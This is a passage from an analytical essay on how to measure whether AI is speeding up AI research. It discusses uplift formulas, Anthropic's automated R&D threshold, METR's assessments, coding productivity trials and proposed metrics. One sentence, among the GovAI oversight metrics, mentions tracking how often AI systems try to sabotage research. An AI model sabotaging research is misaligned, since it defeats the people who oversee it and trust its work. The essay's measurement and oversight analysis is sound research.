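| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.14 / 1.09 | 1.27 / 1.18 | 1.36 / 1.24 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's basic estimate) | 1.37 / 1.24 | 1.77 / 1.51 | 2.07 / 1.71 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 1.52 / 1.34 | 2.14 / 1.76 | 2.64 / 2.09 |

People who accept the same general formula can thus estimate anything from a 9 percent gain to a doubling. The formula also gives only the speed of progress at a given moment. It leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency of discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

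In practice, compute grows too. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's exponent multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45) without any help from AI. In one of his scenarios, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then go about five times as fast, before accounting for diminishing returns, but AI assistance would contribute only a factor of two. An outsider who credited the whole fivefold rise to AI would greatly overstate AI's contribution, though they would be right that research had sped up dramatically.

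### Two thresholds called "2x"

With the central exponents, doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole takes an uplift of about 5.3, because research has to go 2.5 times as fast to make up for the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which doesn't speed up. A company with an uplift of 4 could therefore truthfully say that AI had doubled the speed of its research, even though the pace of AI progress had not doubled.

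| | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift that doubles research speed | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Uplift that doubles AI progress | 21.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The distinction affects Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, which includes a threshold for automated R&D. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic refers in one place to the pace of "AI progress" and in another to compressing two years of "AI R&D progress" into one. Kwa compares the threshold with an uplift of about 3.5, and Greenblatt compares it with one of about 5.3.

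Anthropic's own conversion is far more conservative than either. Anthropic concluded that the uplift of about 4 reported by its staff yielded an overall multiplier below 2. Greenblatt's central formula gives a similar result, about 1.75. But Anthropic added that reaching 2 through greater productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40.

Greenblatt is very skeptical of this, at least if "uplift" means serial labor acceleration. He thinks an uplift of 40 would speed up progress by much more than a factor of two. As he understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of around 8. If Anthropic relies on a different model to make decisions, he wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it. He allows that Anthropic may instead have been talking about survey answers that don't correspond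 to any precise kind of uplift, in which case a poll result of 40 might go with a much smaller true uplift.

Anthropic's two statements can both be correct. In a Cobb–Douglas formula, each doubling of labor raises progress by the same proportion. If labor and compute are complements, however, extra labor helps less and less once compute is scarce. The more general formula that Kwa used for code illustrates this, with Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as weights and an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 0.55. An uplift of 4 then gives AI progress of about 1.5, an uplift of 40 gives about 2, and unlimited labor gives only 2.1. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb–Douglas, but he is uncertain. The disagreement may therefore be about how well a company can make up for scarce chips with more thought, for instance by designing smaller experiments that predict the results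 of large ones.

### A steeper trend in capabilities

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of how productive researchers are. Anthropic does this with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams, to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together on one scale, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The April version drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

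Anthropic took each of its models that had scored higher than all its earlier ones, then fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. Depending on which of three models it used as the point where the lines meet, the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. That range is wide and should be treated with caution, since each line is fitted to only a few models. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

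The threshold describes a doubling caused by AI, so a slope change of at least 1.86, though about the right size, doesn't show that the threshold has been met. A capability trend also reflects staff numbers, computing power and new ideas. Anthropic treats the trend as a way to rule acceleration out. If capabilities aren't improving faster, AI can't be speeding them up, but if they are, the cause still has to be found.

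Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. Interviews can establish who had an idea, but they are less reliable for estimating how much longer the same people would have taken without AI, for the same reasons that the productivity surveys are.

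A change in method has steepened the trend before. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise scores quickly whether or not AI helped to invent it.

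Anthropic also argued that the trend's steeper slope could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute, because any AI acceleration that went into building it would have come from earlier models. This is correct as a point about measurement, but Greenblatt objects that it gives little reassurance, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

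### Does acceleration require replacement?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. That reason directly addresses only the replacement half of the threshold. To rule out the acceleration half, Anthropic also had to assume, and to its credit said so, that dramatic acceleration would require either abilities broad enough to replace at least many senior researchers or extreme specialized abilities whose effects would be readily apparent.

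Anthropic defends the assumption by arguing that a great deal of talent and computing already goes into improving its models, so a moderately useful addition won't double the output. This is reasonable, but machines have often multiplied people's output without being able to replace them. One farmer with a tractor, for example, can work land that once needed a large crew, even though the tractor can't decide what to plant or when to sell.

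In Kwa's basic model, AI only writes code, so it can't replace anyone whose job includes judgment. On his assumptions, doubling research speed would take about 12 times as much code as before AI, and doubling overall AI progress about 28 times. Neither figure is impossible, and Kwa's simple extrapolation put Anthropic at more than 10 times by the end of June. The doubts about line counts apply here too, but this rough calculation shows how a company might reach either kind of "2x" while still needing every senior researcher.

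It also suggests that Anthropic's conclusion was right for April. Under the same formulas, the first quarter's 5.8-fold code output implies AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is below the threshold on either reading. If AI also helped substantially with other work, the true figure was higher. Estimates of uplift therefore support the conclusion better than Anthropic's continued need for its senior researchers does, and that need will become weaker evidence as models get better at the rest of the work.

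### Verdicts since April

Outside reviewers have accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions about the risk from automated R&D but criticized the evidence for them. The company's February risk report judged this risk to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion.

In September, Anthropic again assessed the risk as low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.1. It wrote that the model remained well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's ability to accelerate internal AI R&D was "in line with current trends". Acceleration that is in line with a trend can still be large, because a steady trend can reach a high level over time.

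In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

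Ratings for different risks are also easy to confuse. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. That rating was for cybersecurity. A model that is extremely good at finding security flaws may also be good at AI research, but OpenAI would need separate evidence to show that.

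### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR published a much fuller investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

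METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based largely on AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

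The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either way, the number depends on both how the index compares models and what happened inside the company.

METR also tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. This last point gives some support to Anthropic's claim in April that human research had steepened the trend.

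"Eighty percent of the acceleration" means 80 percent of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Progress attributable to AI assistance would then be 1.8 times the old pace, slightly below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's outer values gives 1.24 and 2.6. METR's results are therefore compatible with Anthropic being well short of the threshold or well past it.

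Under Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 1.8 would require a researcher uplift of about 4.2, which is more than Kwa inferred from code output in the spring. Uplift may have grown by October, or AI may have helped with much more than code. Scores on well-specified tasks may also have risen faster than general capability, since developers can train on those tasks most easily. The available figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

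Others left out much of this detail when they repeated the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and readers could easily conclude that the company now finishes a model in half the time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) keeps the range of 1.3 to 3 but adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation also assumes that the acceleration itself will keep growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, which makes the assumption more credible. Mowshowitz acknowledges that bottlenecks could still appear and that the estimates could be wrong.

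### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest whose results anyone can inspect, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record builds on the code of the previous one. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

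Four of those records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All were real improvements, but METR rated the ideas behind them as shallow or moderate. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR doesn't treat this as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records looked similar. The records also don't show how many attempts failed or how much guidance people gave. They may undercount AI's part, because people can use a coding agent and submit the result under their own name alone.

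To get a cleaner comparison, METR (2026) ran six models as autonomous agents starting from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model use and chips over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR then retested the agents' solutions many times. In the retests, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but Claude Opus 4.8 showed a real improvement of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent.

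Interviews with two leading contributors and other evidence suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. At that rate, $10,000 of human labor would buy an improvement of about 4 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used chips wastefully. But cheaper runs would probably not have raised the agents' largest speedup. The contest's maintainer would have accepted most of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

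One of the human contributors told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. That is more plausible for a model that trains in under two minutes than for one that takes months to train in a data center, so exponents estimated at one scale of research may not hold at another. Small-scale work can still matter at the frontier. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

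Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. METR's figures from July are therefore already a poor guide to what the best agents can do. But catching up with a human record is easier than setting a new one, and only new records move research forward.

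METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the speedrun, and found no clear acceleration in the public record as of August. METR warns that AI companies may be making such discoveries faster and keeping them secret.

### A faster component inside a large training run

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is one of the few public cases in which both the size of an AI-made improvement and its effect on a frontier model are known. Amdahl's law explains why a 23 percent speedup of one component cut training time by only 1 percent. If the component became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19 percent. For that to reduce total training time by 1 percent, the component must have accounted for only about 5 percent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5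 percent.

In Greenblatt's formula, this kind of gain increases compute rather than labor. Cutting training time by 1 percent is like having 1 percent more chips for training, and if the company used all its compute this way, research would go about 0.45 percent faster. The calculation from researcher uplift omits such gains because it holds compute at 1. Other gains of this kind can be larger. METR quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process whose results made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

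Savings like AlphaEvolve's also complicate Anthropic's expectation that powerful specialized abilities would be readily apparent. Doubling a company's effective computing power would take about 69 separate savings of 1 percent. An AI system that found all of them over a year would make a large difference to the company, but no single saving would look like a breakthrough to the engineer who approved it.

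## Weak measured effects taken as evidence of weak ability

People also err in the opposite direction, concluding that AI can't do the work because a trial found that it saved people little time, or because a software company still employs as many programmers as it did two years ago. They assume that an able system would already have had a visible effect. Dario Amodei's critics made a similar assumption when they judged his forecast about code by whether Anthropic had fired its engineers.

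### METR's 2025 trial

A widely cited example is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, which found that AI slowed programmers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to complete on large public software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

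When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had described each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't choose easier or less valuable tasks once they knew they could use AI.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

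The trial found an effect for these developers using these tools on these tasks. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that later models won't speed up the same ones. They found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

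Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues therefore treat the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real projects than benchmarks suggest. But in preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core code for tasks from several of the same projects, though they typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. It would often have been wrong to infer from the slowdown that the model couldn't write such code.

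The press mostly used the trial to support claims about the economy. The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) cited it and said AI's promised productivity gains seemed "very far from materializing". Fortune wrote that the research challenged the dominant story of AI making workplaces more efficient. Both were discussing AI's effects rather than its ability, but 16 expert maintainers are a small basis for conclusions about a whole economy. The blog Second Thoughts accepted the result but warned readers against inferring weak ability from it, writing that the study "doesn't expose AI coding tools as a fraud" and that the limitations might be temporary.

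### The second experiment

METR started another experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
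|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why they considered the new estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

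Suppose a developer has eight short tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 5 percent, and two long tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer holds back the long tasks and submits only the short ones, the experiment will find a saving of 5 percent. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19. The larger saving could also be misleading if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either long task.

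Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent on one task and spend the next hour on another while it runs. If the developer counts that hour towards both tasks, AI looks slower than it is. Leaving out all the waiting time could make AI look faster than it is, if the developer kept stopping to check on the agent.

METR thinks that the estimates probably understate the speed-up and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

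A later reanalysis of the public data found an average speed-up of 6 percent across all participants. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the speed-up was 12 percent, compared with 5 percent on the others. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25 percent. The one-hour cutoff was partly chosen to bring out a large difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, it fits METR's explanation, because if AI helps most on tasks where developers expect it to, holding back those tasks lowers the average.

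Some posts made the opposite mistake and claimed that METR's new numbers showed an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley (2026) responds to them in *METR's developer productivity research*. The figure applies only to the ten returning developers, and its confidence interval includes zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the new data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration", but adds that the method has become unreliable. The case for acceleration therefore depends largely on METR's interviews and on the likely direction of the bias.

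METR listed several replacements for the old design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that fewer developers drop out or hold back tasks. It could give everyone the same task, which would prevent them from holding any back, but that task might be unlike their normal work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would measure effects less precisely. METR also planned to use questionnaires, records of AI use and tests of agents working alone.

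### How an able system can have little effect

The same system can slow down an expert and speed up a newcomer. Suppose that instructing the AI and checking its work take one hour, and that it succeeds 40 percent of the time. By the earlier formula, *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, an expert who needs two hours by hand will take an average of 2.2 hours with AI, or 10 percent longer. A newcomer who needs eight hours by hand will take an average of 5.8 hours, or about 28 percent less. The newcomer may need longer to check the result, but would still save a little time on average with two extra hours of checking.

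Review was only part of the reason AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial. In a sample of screen recordings, developers spent about 9 percent of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4 percent waiting for it. If these shares held for all tasks, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without either, it would still have taken about 103 minutes, so the time developers saved on writing code and looking things up must have gone into other activities, such as writing prompts.

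AI may also fit badly into existing work. The developers knew many things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line kept the software compatible with old data. A model capable of writing the right code might still get it wrong without this information, and explaining it all could take longer than making the change.

The trial gives little support to another explanation for weak measured effects, that people need time to learn new tools. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. The estimated speed-up for users with more than 50 hours was about 25 percent at first, but it came from a single developer. It fell to roughly zero once it included the tasks of a second developer, who had misstated their experience and later reported more than 100 hours.

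Even when individuals become faster, a bottleneck elsewhere can hide the gain. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms and estimate that coding agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The effects on completed tasks and projects were small and statistically insignificant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Code review absorbed part of the gain, so the small change in finished software is weak evidence about how well the agents write code.

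The same study found no significant effect of agents on employment. Its estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent in the number of engineers. The firms could therefore have lost one engineer in ten without the study detecting it.

Even a precise finding of no job losses would be weak evidence about what AI can do. If AI makes every engineer 25 percent more productive, a company can produce the same amount with 20 percent fewer engineers, or keep them all and produce 25 percent more. Its choice depends on how much more software it can sell. Layoffs are equally weak evidence that AI can do the job, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

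Sometimes, however, an effect is small because the system lacks an ability the work requires. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR based its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks with easily checked results. The estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. A model could be excellent at METR's tasks but poor at a project whose goals keep changing. A direct test, like Epoch AI's trial on its own employees' work, can reveal such a weakness more clearly than a productivity statistic.

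### When a missing effect counts against ability

How much we learn from finding no effect depends on how likely an able system would have been to produce a measurable one. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a system can do most of a job. If an able system would produce a measurable effect 90 percent of the time, and an unable one never would, then finding no effect lowers that chance to about 9 percent (0.05 / 0.55). If an able system would produce one only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 41 percent (0.35 / 0.85).

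A missing effect is therefore good evidence against ability when people use the system heavily, have a strong incentive to benefit from it, and measure the outcome well. METR's first trial met two of these conditions fairly well. Developers used AI on about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where they could, and METR measured the time they took. Their incentive to work fast was weaker, since METR paid them by the hour. The trial is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 could not do such tasks with little enough supervision to save expert maintainers time. This is a narrow conclusion about the ability of models that are now far out of date.

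In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge made a similar argument about software in general. He argued that if AI made developers so productive, there should be a flood of "shovelware", software produced in bulk with little care, but he didn't see one. Mason (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, quotes Judge's finding that AI seemed to slow his own work by a median of 21 percent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. New apps are a sensible measure because independent developers have a strong incentive to release them and app stores make them easy to find. But Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful.

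Releases of new apps then rose sharply. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Judge may have been right about the tools of early 2025, but his evidence was out of date within months.

*App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by only 2 percent in the first half of 2026. This is better evidence that the extra apps have been of little value to users so far than that AI can't build software. People have limited time for apps however well AI builds them, so a sceptic who cited downloads would have a weaker argument than Judge's, which used the number of new apps.

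AI companies come closer to meeting the first two conditions, since their staff use AI heavily and have strong reasons to make it work. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks at Anthropic. If it had found no acceleration there, that would have been more informative about ability than a small effect among open-source developers.

### Rapid progress with slow effects

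Sceptics can expect AI to change society slowly and still think it is very able. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on these improvements. If so, small effects today don't show that AI systems are weak.

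Kapoor and colleagues base their argument that AI still has limits on tests of ability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the evaluations with better models, so its conclusion about ability can change without any new data on jobs or productivity.

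Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat bottlenecks as permanent. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They think people too often end the discussion there, and want to ask how drug testing could become faster. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that calling AI "normal" doesn't understate its impact, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

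Their claim about pace still needs evidence for each kind of work. It is more convincing for medicine, where new treatments must pass through regulators and hospitals, than for research inside a company like Anthropic, which can change how it reviews code without waiting for anyone else. METR found no obvious bottleneck there for the next year.

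## Measurements that keep ability, use and effect apart

Enthusiasts and sceptics would both have to guess less if companies measured ability, use and effect separately. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its consequences. Four mainly concern human oversight, for example how often AI systems try to sabotage research, and two are staff surveys. The table lists the other eight, with the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

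| Measurement | Bears on | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's results on R&D tests | Capability | High | Low |
| Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams | Capability | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How researchers divide their time | Adoption | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How the company divides its computing power | Adoption | Moderate to high | High |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Adoption | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
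| Compute needed for a fixed result | Progress, whatever its cause | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Indirect sign | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | Indirect sign | High | Moderate |

Companies publish many test results, which are easy to produce and reveal little confidential information. They probably also track their computing power closely to control costs, so if they don't publish those figures, it is mainly to keep them secret rather than because they are hard to collect.

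### Tests of ability

R&D tests can give early warning, because AI systems usually gain an ability before staff rely on it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore classifies benchmarks as possible leading indicators and data from inside companies as trailing ones. But scores can overstate ability if the test tasks have leaked into a model's training data. In January 2026, CSET also knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction.

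Comparing AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks can show what people and AI each contribute. Suppose people alone score 50 points, AI alone 60 and mixed teams 70. The AI is better than these people at these tasks, but the people still improve its work. If mixed teams also scored 60, the people would be adding nothing. The 20-point gain from people alone to mixed teams is a real effect of AI, though only under the conditions of the experiment.

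The result also depends on how skilled the people are and how they have to work with the AI. Teams of people and AI tend to do better on long, vague tasks, while AI alone tends to do better on well-defined ones, so the choice of tasks can decide the outcome. Skilled participants are expensive, and recruiting different people each year makes it hard to follow a trend.

### Records of use

Software could record how researchers divide their time by classifying the activity on their screens. If they moved from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its output, this would be strong evidence that AI had taken over some of the work. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it would count an hour of exhausting review the same as an hour of easy typing. Researchers' time use can also shift because their priorities change for reasons unrelated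 to AI. The main obstacle is privacy, since many employees would dislike being monitored this way.

Another measure of use is the computing power a company uses for *internal inference*, which means running trained models for its own staff. Comparing this with the computing power used to serve customers helps separate automation from growth, because both amounts will rise if the company simply gets bigger. The figure can mislead when a more efficient model does the same work with less computing power.

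Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on how much of AI companies' R&D spending goes to inference. They quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement doesn't include the starting share, which must have been 1 percent or less because a share can't exceed 100 percent. The increase could have been from 0.01 to 1 percent, or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

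A permission list covers which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human review each action needs. Companies that use agents have already made most of these decisions and would only have to write them down. However, the list doesn't record what happens in practice. An agent may never launch the large training runs it is allowed to launch, and a required reviewer may approve everything without looking.

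CSET suggests two measures that would reveal much more about who has the ideas than hours or permissions do. One is how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. The other is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship.

### Progress and its causes

A company can measure its research progress by how much less compute it needs each year to reach a fixed result, such as a certain benchmark score. If it needs half as much as last year, its efficiency has doubled. This measure doesn't track the best achievable result. The best score on a benchmark might stay at 75 percent for years while the compute needed to score 50 percent keeps falling.

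This measure can also rise because models get larger, without any new ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company could therefore record a bigger gain from an idea it already had just by training larger models.

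Estimates of the normal rate also vary, from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year among those Cunningham and colleagues collected. The differences depend partly on scale and on how much of the training process each estimate covers. If a company announces a fivefold gain, readers need to compare it with the company's earlier gains, calculated in the same way, to know whether progress has sped up.

Finding the cause takes other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of R&D labor and computing power. This would show how much each contributes, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but directly relevant to Greenblatt's disagreement with Anthropic about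 how well extra labor can make up for scarce chips.

Headcount and spending are even weaker evidence. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but it might also hire more, because people become more valuable while the tasks they do limit the pace of everything else. Compute's share of R&D spending should rise as AI replaces labor, but it also rises for other reasons. If a company spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else, the share is 60 percent. Spending another $800 million on a larger training run raises it to 78 percent, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

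### Epoch AI's automation scale

A company can also go through the work task by task. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks is detailed enough for this, because Denain, Kwon and Ho split any task whose parts AI seemed likely to automate at very different times. They rated how far they thought current AI systems automate each task on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing |
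| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking things up |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

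The scale runs from "not used", which describes what staff do, to "autonomous", which can also describe a system's ability. A rating of 0 could mean that no AI system can do the task or that nobody has tried using one. The rating of 2 also covers effect, because its description includes speed.

Suppose an AI system has shown in tests that it can monitor a training run alone, but the company still has an engineer watch every run. One rater could reasonably give this task a 5 and another a 2. Two ratings would solve the problem, one for the highest level at which AI has done the task acceptably in a test and one for the level at which staff normally use it. Anthropic's figures for August, when AI did 26 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision, resemble a rating of 4 for use only.

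The three researchers admit that their ratings are quite subjective. They suggest using the list to survey researchers about the uplift they get on each task, or to sort a company's records of AI use. An average rating would still be hard to interpret, because it would give writing a memo as much weight as deciding which experiment to run.

When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the list's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the planning the agents did. Suppose agents produce 100 million tokens in a week, 1 percent of them for planning, and people write another 250,000 tokens of plans. The agents would then have written 80 percent of the planning text. This is probably not the situation at OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities, but the token count alone can't rule it out.

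One of GovAI's two surveys would ask about AI's role each time a company approved a large training run or divided its compute among teams. The questions would cover whether AI had proposed the options, made a recommendation that people adopted, or identified a risk that changed the decision. Researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would also reveal much about the company's strategy.

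### Five readings from an imaginary company

Suppose a company announces that AI has made its research much faster. It employed the same number of researchers in both years and publishes five readings:

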